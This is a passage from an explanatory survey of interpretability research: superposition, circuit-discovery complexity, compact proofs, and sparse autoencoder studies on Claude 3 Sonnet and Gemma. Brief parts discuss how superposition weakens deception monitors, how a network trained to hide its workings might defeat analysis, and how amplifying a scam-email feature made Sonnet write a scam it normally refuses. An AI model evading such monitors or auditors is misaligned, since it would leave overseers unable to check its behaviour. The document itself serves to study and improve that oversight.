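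Richer tasks may make it easier to rule out competing explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between them. The addition network has 12,769 inputs and 113 outputs, and an explanation has to match the size of its scores as well as its answers. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, though the decline stopped at about four operations. But the disagreement over the Clock shows that even with thousands of inputs, two accounts of the same step may remain possible.

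### What "in principle" costs

The argument from full access does not establish how long it would take to find an explanation. The addition network's 512 neurons form about 10^154 possible subsets, far too many to test each one as a candidate circuit. A better search method might avoid most of that work, and computational complexity theory studies when such methods exist.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to answer questions about circuits in layered networks without attention. They precisely defined a range of questions that researchers ask, such as which is the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output, and proved that many of them are intractable. For a typical intractable question, a method that was fast and correct on every network would also give fast solutions to a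 large family of famous problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, and no fast solution to any of them is known. Accepting an approximate answer or limiting certain properties of the network or the circuit often does not help. Some more modest questions can be solved efficiently.

These worst-case results show that no fast method will work on every possible network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the famous problems really are hard. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to understand. Such proofs usually construct special networks with a difficult puzzle built in, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything similar. Companies routinely solve large scheduling problems, which are also hard in the worst case, because real timetables have regularities that software can exploit. Nanda and colleagues also used regularities to find the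 circular algorithm. One of them, Tom Lieberum, noticed periodic patterns inside the network, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights instead of searching through subsets of neurons.

The results still matter for anyone who wants guarantees. Automated tools for finding circuits have to use shortcuts, and a shortcut that works on most networks can fail without warning on another. GPT-2 small's backup heads are a mild example, since a search that tests one head at a time misses them. Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases, and a network deliberately trained to hide its workings might well not be one.

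### Turning an explanation into a proof

A test that a wrong explanation could not pass by luck would help. One candidate is to use the explanation to prove something about the network, such as its accuracy. The simplest proof that a network is accurate is to run it on every input. This is easy for 12,769 sums but infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. Understanding how the network works could make the proof shorter.

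In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used explanations of how small networks work to shorten proofs of how well they perform. The networks were one-layer transformers with attention but no neurons, trained to output the largest number in a list. If the list has four numbers, each between 0 and 63, checking every list takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number multiplies that by 64. If the explanation is that attention favours larger numbers and the output copies whatever attention selects, much of the checking reduces to comparing numbers in pairs, and there are only 4,096 pairs however long the list is.

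The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. To be valid, the proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. A poor explanation therefore gives a weak guarantee, such as "at least 10%" for a network that is almost always right, but never a false one. The strength of the guarantee is thus a measure of how faithful the explanation is. This measure is also less vulnerable to the problem of multiple explanations, because any explanation that yields a short proof of a strong guarantee is good enough for that purpose.

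Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the large number of small errors with no pattern. Each is negligible alone, but a proof that assumes the worst about all of them at once guarantees very little. The researchers could only slightly shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. They suggest that estimates of typical errors could replace worst-case assumptions. That would make the method easier to extend to larger models, but the result would no longer be a guarantee against rare failures.

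## Superposition: how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons

The addition network was easier to interpret than most because it used only a handful of frequencies. A language model deals with far more concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models store information about people who are only slightly famous, including several of the researchers, and who probably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. There are presumably more such people than a model has neurons, even before counting other kinds of concepts.

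According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the concepts it uses. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose concepts they had chosen themselves.

### A network that compresses and reconstructs

Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature might stand for "written in French" or "mentions a dog". It is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original:

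$$h = Wx$$

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

$W$ is a table of weights with one column for each feature. An active feature adds its column, multiplied by its value, to $h$, so the column is that feature's direction. To read a feature back, the network uses the transpose $W^T$, which multiplies $h$ by the same column entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is high if $h$ points in the feature's direction. The network then adds a bias $b$, and the ReLU changes negative totals to zero, as in the neuron of the first section.

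Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ adds to the loss. This imitates real data, where some concepts improve a model's predictions much more than others.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. Any overlap between two directions would cause an error whenever either feature was active, and this error would always outweigh the benefit of the overlap. The ReLU removes some of these errors by setting negative scores for absent features to zero, which is the correct value.

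With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was active 20% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

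### Five features on a pentagon

Suppose the five directions all have length 1 and neighbours are 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for other pairs. The table gives the scores when only A is active and when A and C are both active, always at full strength. The bias is −0.309.

| Feature | Angle | A active: score | After bias and ReLU | A and C active: score | After bias and ReLU |
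|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| B | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| C | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| D | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| E | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the negative scores for C and D, and the bias removes the interference of 0.309 on B and E, leaving only A. Its value is 0.691 instead of 1, but the network can correct this by making every direction about 20% longer and enlarging the bias to match. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks did lengthen the directions to make up for the bias.

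When A and C are both active, the readout is wrong. They point in partly opposite directions, so each scores only 0.191. B is inactive, but it lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, for a score of 0.618. After the bias is applied, only B remains. A and C together produce the same two numbers in $h$ as B alone at a strength of 0.618, so no readout method could tell the two cases apart.

Neighbouring features can be active together without this problem. If A and B are both active, each scores 1.309, which the bias reduces to 1, and the other three scores are negative. So five of the ten possible pairs read back correctly at full strength. In trained networks, features that often occurred together ended up perpendicular if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

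### Why sharing pays only for rare features

The pentagon works as long as features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 2% of all inputs, which is a tenth of the inputs with any active feature. If each is active on 1% of inputs, that tenth falls to a fiftieth. At 50%, two or more are active on about four in five of all inputs, and the readout would usually be wrong.

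The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features in one dimension, an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The network stores the first minus the second, and reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel and the network reads both as absent, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network stores one feature perfectly and always reports the other as absent, the error is $p$. Sharing the dimension is better whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 1\%$ its error is 50 times smaller.

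How a network stores features depends on their importance too. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how rare the features were and making the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on the combination, the network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The researchers find this somewhat hopeful because it suggests that networks can avoid superposition entirely under the right conditions. But they expect that removing it from a language model would greatly reduce performance, because so many concepts in language are rare.

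### Room for many directions

Five directions in a plane have to overlap a lot, but a large network has thousands of dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap between two random directions is the sum of $n$ small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel, leaving a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. In a space that size, more than 10 billion features can be assigned random directions with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular.

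Small overlaps add up, though, when many features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how large a layer must be to keep the total error small. If ten features are active at full strength and the tolerable error is 0.1, it is enough for each overlap to be below 0.01. With 100 active features, each overlap must be below 0.001. Because overlaps shrink only with the square root of the width, that takes about 100 times as many neurons. The width needed to read $M$ features, of which at most $k$ are active, therefore grows roughly as

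$$k^2 \log M$$

The required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, but much faster with the number active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement can do much better if the network reads each feature with a weighted sum of activations. A more elaborate method, which searches for a small set of features that would explain the whole activation, needs a width that grows only in proportion to $k$.

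This difference affects what researchers can conclude from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum. In the two-feature example, the best weighted sum explains only half the variation in each feature, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it when they are rare. As Shi and colleagues note, a probe's poor performance therefore does not prove that the network lacks the information.

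### What overlap does to a neuron

In the pentagon, the two numbers in $h$ act as neurons. The first is 1 when A is active, 0.309 when B or E is active, and −0.809 when C or D is active. A researcher who records 0.309 cannot tell whether B is active, E is active, or A is weakly active. The best-known neuron of this kind is in an image network and responds to both cats and cars. According to one argument from 2026, however, most neurons have a single meaning.

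To see how neurons come to share features, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of 100 features using 40 neurons. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were active 30% of the time or more, each neuron responded to only one feature. At 10%, a few neurons also responded weakly to other features, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

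In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would conclude that it had one meaning. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in real language models often show this pattern, with a clear meaning at high activation and mixed meanings at lower activation.

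But a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in two neurons, with both feature directions rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back separates the features completely. Polysemantic neurons can also appear in small networks with enough neurons for every feature, because the random starting weights happen to push several features onto the same neuron.

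Superposition makes it hard for a safety auditor to list a model's features. If each neuron stood for one concept, the auditor could list the concepts by going through the neurons, then check which ones take part in a given behaviour. Overlap also makes it less reliable to monitor for deception by measuring how closely a model's activation resembles those recorded on deceptive text, since unrelated features can overlap with that pattern and raise the score. Garg and colleagues show that resemblance is a poor guide in general, because a network can store "cat" and "happy" in directions that overlap heavily and still read both perfectly, provided that the direction it uses to read each one is perpendicular to the direction in which it stores the other.

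Attackers can also exploit interference. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small input changes that did the most damage to their toy models' output. The models became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes when superposition formed. The researchers hesitate to extend this result to real models because there are other explanations for the same weakness.

### Computing with shared neurons

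The networks discussed so far mostly store features and read them back. A language model also has to combine features, for example to detect that a text is both a question and about medicine. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies the task of computing many such combinations at once, each the AND of two input features, with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition.

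Storage and computation turn out to have very different limits. Although $n$ neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with $n$, Adler and Shavit prove that they can compute at most about

$$\frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

The proof counts bits. The weights have to specify which pairs of inputs the network combines, and specifying a set of $M$ combinations takes about $M \log M$ bits because there are so many possible sets. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $M$ can be at most about $n^2 / \log n$. For 1,000 neurons, this gives roughly 100,000 features, ignoring constant factors. The limit holds for any network design, even one that sometimes makes mistakes.

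Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit and make no errors, as long as only a few input features are active at a time. Training may not find such networks, but Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Earlier toy models provide weaker evidence because, according to *Compressed Computation* (2025), their computations were largely trivial.

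The result implies that the number of weights in a network limits how many computed features a researcher would need to list. But that limit is high for large models, which have billions of weights, and Adler and Shavit say that such models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features.

### Evidence from large language models

Elhage and colleagues are confident only that superposition occurs in some networks, and say it is "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models to real networks. The exact shapes, such as pentagons, are among the results they trust least outside the toy models.

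Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested for superposition in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Without a list of the concepts a model stores, they treated each token as a feature. A model with a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions cannot make all its token directions perpendicular. In the weights that produce the final scores, which contain one direction per token, they found that the average squared overlap between directions fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$ as the width $m$ increased.

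They then tested how the overlaps affect performance by varying the amount of superposition in a version of the toy model. They did this by changing how strongly training penalised large weights. With little superposition, most of the loss came from features that the network had dropped, so the benefit of a wider network depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss came from overlaps and fell as $1/m$, where $m$ is the network's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. Doubling the width therefore halved the loss.

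The language models behaved much like the second case. After subtracting a part of the loss that does not depend on a model's size, such as the unpredictability of language itself, Liu and colleagues found that the rest fell as

$$\frac{1}{m^{0.91}}$$

with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave 0.88.

This match is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so the overlaps alone do not show that training arranged the tokens carefully. Another simple model, in which many weights do the same job with independent errors, also predicts a loss that falls as $1/m$, although Liu and colleagues argue that this model applies to networks with more capacity than their task requires. They also acknowledge that they did not measure the losses contributed by the layers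 between input and output. Shi and colleagues accept the connection with the data but say that its mechanism has not been established.

Tokens are also the easiest features to examine, and the concepts that matter for a decision, such as "this request is harmful", are not on any such list. The argument that models store these concepts in superposition is indirect. Language contains very many rare concepts, models appear to know them, and polysemantic neurons are common. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

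### Are features straight directions?

The toy model assumes that each feature has one fixed direction, that a stronger feature goes further along it, and that active features add up. Researchers call the corresponding claim about real models the linear representation hypothesis. Early evidence came from lists of numbers that represent words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Another reason to expect straight directions is that a neuron computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature stored along one direction in a single step, while other arrangements would take several layers to decode.

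Some concepts in a language model take more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps later, much as the addition network used its dials. A circle needs two dimensions, so a researcher who looked for a single "day of the week" direction would not find one.

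Researchers have since found other curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moving a model's activations along the curves for colour and temperature changed its descriptions of them smoothly and predictably. The curves therefore affect the output and are not just a way of plotting the data. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes one curve for the mean of a set of values and another for their spread. Combining the two did not reproduce the model's actual activations when both quantities varied, so these features do not simply add together.

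The interpretation of such shapes is still open. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which ordinary straight directions produce rings when the features are correlated, as days of the week are. A ring could therefore be one circular feature or several straight ones that training has placed in order. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the circle of weekdays itself. It takes 49,678 pieces of web text that end in a weekday and records the activation for each one with all seven days in turn as the last word. If the surrounding text puts an activation between two days, all seven should shift together, whereas a position on a ring would represent something about time.

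Part of the disagreement is over what the linear representation hypothesis claims. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Garg and colleagues separate the claim that features are represented as directions that add together from the claim that a weighted sum can recover them, and show that the second is more demanding.

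*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strongest version, in which every feature is a separate straight direction, "almost certainly false" for transformers. Some small networks store different classes at different distances along the same direction. The same review finds abundant evidence that straight directions are a good approximation for some concepts over a useful range. That may be enough to detect or strengthen a concept, but an auditor needs to know when the approximation fails. Studies cited in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that refusal and truthfulness each occupy several dimensions, which fits the warning from Barez and colleagues that a model may represent refusal in more than one place.

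## Sparse autoencoders: extracting millions of concepts from Claude 3 Sonnet

If a language model stores its concepts as overlapping directions, researchers need to know the directions before they can read the concepts. Researchers chose the concepts for the toy networks in the last section, but for a real model they have to work out both the concepts and their directions from the activations.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used one to get readable features from a model with one layer and 512 neurons. In May 2024, their group at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then publicly available. Many other researchers took up the method, and over the next year several teams tested whether the features were useful for practical tasks, with mostly poor results.

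### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The autoencoder takes in an activation $x$, such as the residual stream for one token. Its first part, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature $i$ in the dictionary is active:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

This is the neuron calculation from the first section. The second part, the decoder, has one direction $d_i$ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, plus a fixed list of numbers $b$, to reconstruct the activation:

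$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The dictionary contains far more features than $x$ has numbers, so many different sums give the same activation. Training chooses between them by reducing a loss with two terms:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. (Every direction has length 1 here. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.)

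Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 0.309 and 0.951. Feature B of the pentagon in the last section points in this direction, so B at strength 1 reconstructs the activation perfectly. Two other features, one pointing along each number, could also reconstruct it perfectly, with strengths of 0.309 and 0.951. Those strengths add up to 1.26, compared with 1 for B, so B has the lower penalty.

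The penalty relies on the assumption that few concepts are present at once, which can be wrong. In the pentagon's ambiguous case, the activation could come from A and C together or from B alone at 0.618. The autoencoder would output B, because the penalty is smaller for a total of 0.618 than for a total of 2. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true strength is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs 0.9.

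Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful methods for finding sparse sums, partly because those methods might recover features that the model itself cannot use. An encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers of neurons.

Training gives each feature a direction but no name. To label a feature, researchers usually collect texts on which it is active and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They then score the label by giving a language model the description and some new texts, and checking how well it predicts where the feature will be active.

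### What the dictionaries contained

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and together the active features explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

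One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the bridge, and some weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, this feature was the most active every time. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

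The intervention is better evidence than the label. The researchers named the feature based on what activated it, and intervening on it then changed the output as the name predicts, on prompts unrelated to bridges.

Another feature responded to mistakes in code in several programming languages, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Strengthening it on correct code made Sonnet report an error that did not exist. Setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made Sonnet give the result the code would have produced without the bug.

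Some features were relevant to safety, including ones for deception, seeking power, biological weapons and scam emails. Strengthening the scam email feature could make Sonnet write a scam it would normally refuse to write. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into these features, since a model trained on many stories about liars will represent lying whether or not it lies. They say their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

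Features can also help to explain a decision. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much removing each active feature reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible intermediate steps. However, a feature's activity was a poor guide to its effect. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

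"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes this example as somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the important features were mainly about the words of the input or output, perhaps because the interesting computation happened in other layers.

### The missing London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even in their largest dictionary, although Sonnet could name every borough when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them. To look for a borough's feature, they gave the model a phrase naming the borough, took the five features most active on the last token, generated a description of each, and had a person judge whether any description singled out that borough.

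An activation can contain information about something that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example that a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for New York state would be enough to specify New York City. However, an auditor who searched the feature labels for "New York City" would find no match.

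The researchers then tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories, including chemical elements and animals. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often its name occurred in text like the training data. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was similar across the categories, slightly below one divided by the number of working features in the dictionary.

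Many features were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never being active on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Although the largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest, it therefore had only about 11 times as many live features, roughly 12 million.

This gives a way to estimate how large a dictionary needs to be. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working features, over 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The computing power needed for training depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of data. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the data has to grow in proportion to the dictionary, so the computing power grows with the square of the dictionary's size, about 7,000-fold here. This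 is a rough extrapolation, and more efficient methods would lower the figure. Templeton and colleagues think they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, and that finding them all in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

Rare concepts are the least likely to have a feature, which would be a serious problem for an auditor trying to rule out a behaviour. The auditor might need to find a plan that comes up once in a billion tokens.

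A larger dictionary adds missing concepts and also splits existing ones into more specific features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. The training loss can't be used to determine which dictionary has the right set of features, because it measures only reconstruction and sparsity.

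Splitting can also damage the general feature. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" direction can also encode that the word starts with L, which lets the autoencoder activate one feature instead of two and reduces its sparsity penalty. The general feature then stays inactive on "lion". Because of this problem, called feature absorption, a feature can match its label every time it is active and still miss obvious cases.

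Templeton and colleagues found such misses hard to measure. They could check whether the bridge was present when the bridge feature was active, but it was harder to check whether the feature was active whenever the bridge was present. A feature used as an alarm for biological weapons would also have to be active whenever they came up.

### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a model's real concepts to check a dictionary against, so researchers tested whether the features helped with tasks that have right answers. If the features fail on such a task, the autoencoder may have missed a direction the model uses, which is a fault in the method, or the model may have no such direction, which is a problem for the idea of features.

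In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison on a practical safety task, recognising when a user intends harm. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and started with standard sets of harmful and harmless requests. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and wrapped some alarming text in harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training examples.

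They expected features to do well on this second set. A linear probe weighs every number in the activation, so it might pick up accidental differences between the two groups of training examples. They thought a detector that used only a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to do so.

The result was the opposite. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A detector based on a single feature could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features fit them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

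The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. The score barely changed on familiar test examples but fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Some of the information the probe needed was therefore in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

This failure is mainly evidence against the method. The successful probe is a single direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and the dictionary did not contain it. But Smith and colleagues point out that the probe's direction may be a mixture of many concepts, and that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of anything the model represents. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it. They could not tell how much each explanation contributed to the failure. Partly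 because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Because a result on a single task could be a fluke, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they chose whichever of several ordinary detectors did best on a set of practice examples, then tested whether adding feature-based detectors to the options improved the final result. A feature-based detector did best on the practice examples for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these detectors slightly lowered average performance.

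Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder in ways that might favour features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. None of these changes gave features an advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, the features often did worse than an ordinary probe.

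One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the researchers tested the detector on sentences in other languages. The dictionary had a feature for living rooms, but the detector also used seven others, including one about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the score by 0.024, so part of the failure on this task came from how the researchers chose features from the dictionary.

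### Steering, and the quality of the labels

*Scaling Monosemanticity* had suggested that features were good for changing a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this use of features with simpler methods, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features, which should have favoured the autoencoders. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples. *AxBench* also tested detection, scored on the same scale as before. For steering, a language model rated whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

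| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting the words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

The two rows for features suggest that poor labels caused much of the problem in detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best matched the examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. But the better score was still barely above the 0.914 of a program that counted words and used no information from inside the model.

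Better detection did not improve steering. One explanation is that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that a feature's activation on the input is a poor guide to how well it steers, and that choosing features by their effect on the output closes most of the gap with other methods. This agrees with the Kobe Bryant example, where the most active features were mostly not the most important. Splitting seems to matter too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that steering can improve if researchers include the related features into which a concept has split.

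Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, a feature active on posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". With these labels, steering came close to LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute and scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, but it still did worse than prompting. Their method kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result shows that some features steer well, but an arbitrary concept may not have such a feature.

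Steering with sparse autoencoder features works less well than prompting, but this is not a very serious problem for the features, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. It is worse that they also do less well than a difference between two averages, since that method takes far less compute and also works through a single direction. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering a controlled way of damaging a model, and value it mainly as a check that a feature's label is right.

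### Two training runs, two dictionaries

If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained in the same way should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, choosing the matches to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions closely matched its partner's.

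On Pythia 160M, a small model, the two runs shared 42% of their features, with about 32,000 features in each dictionary. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each, they shared 30%. With nine autoencoders trained on the small model, on average about 35% of each dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the features found in only one run were interpretable. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The closest match in the other run, a feature for fragments of longer words, was barely similar.

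This result is harder to attribute to poor labels or too few examples, and it bears on the idea of features itself. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less. This is evidence against the explanation that the model has many more features than either dictionary can hold and each run finds a different sample of real ones, because larger dictionaries should then agree more. However, longer training increased the agreement, so some of the difference may come from stopping too early.

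Consistency between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. The type Templeton and colleagues used, with the penalty described above, was more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of the older type found more than 90% of features in both runs.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model really uses. Similarly, many incompatible explanations of the tiny XOR networks passed the same tests. A feature can still be a real direction that changes the output when strengthened. But the result undermines the hope of checking a model feature by feature, because another run would have produced a different list.

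### Features from random weights

Label scores should at least differ between a trained model and one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers with the same average and spread, and trained autoencoders on the activations of the resulting networks. They then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored each label by whether a language model could use it to recognise the tokens on which the feature was active.

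For the larger models, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained networks' features. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

A likely reason is that a random network still always converts the same word into the same numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues checked this by giving each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. They also found that features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if the concepts become more abstract. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few in every layer.

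These results show that a high score for a label, a widely used measure of success, is not good evidence that a feature has anything to do with what a model learned. They do little to undermine the idea of features, because a feature for a single word in a random network is a real pattern that comes from the text. They also don't undermine the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, because a network with random weights does not write sensible text that a feature could change.

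### Searching for concepts that nobody has named

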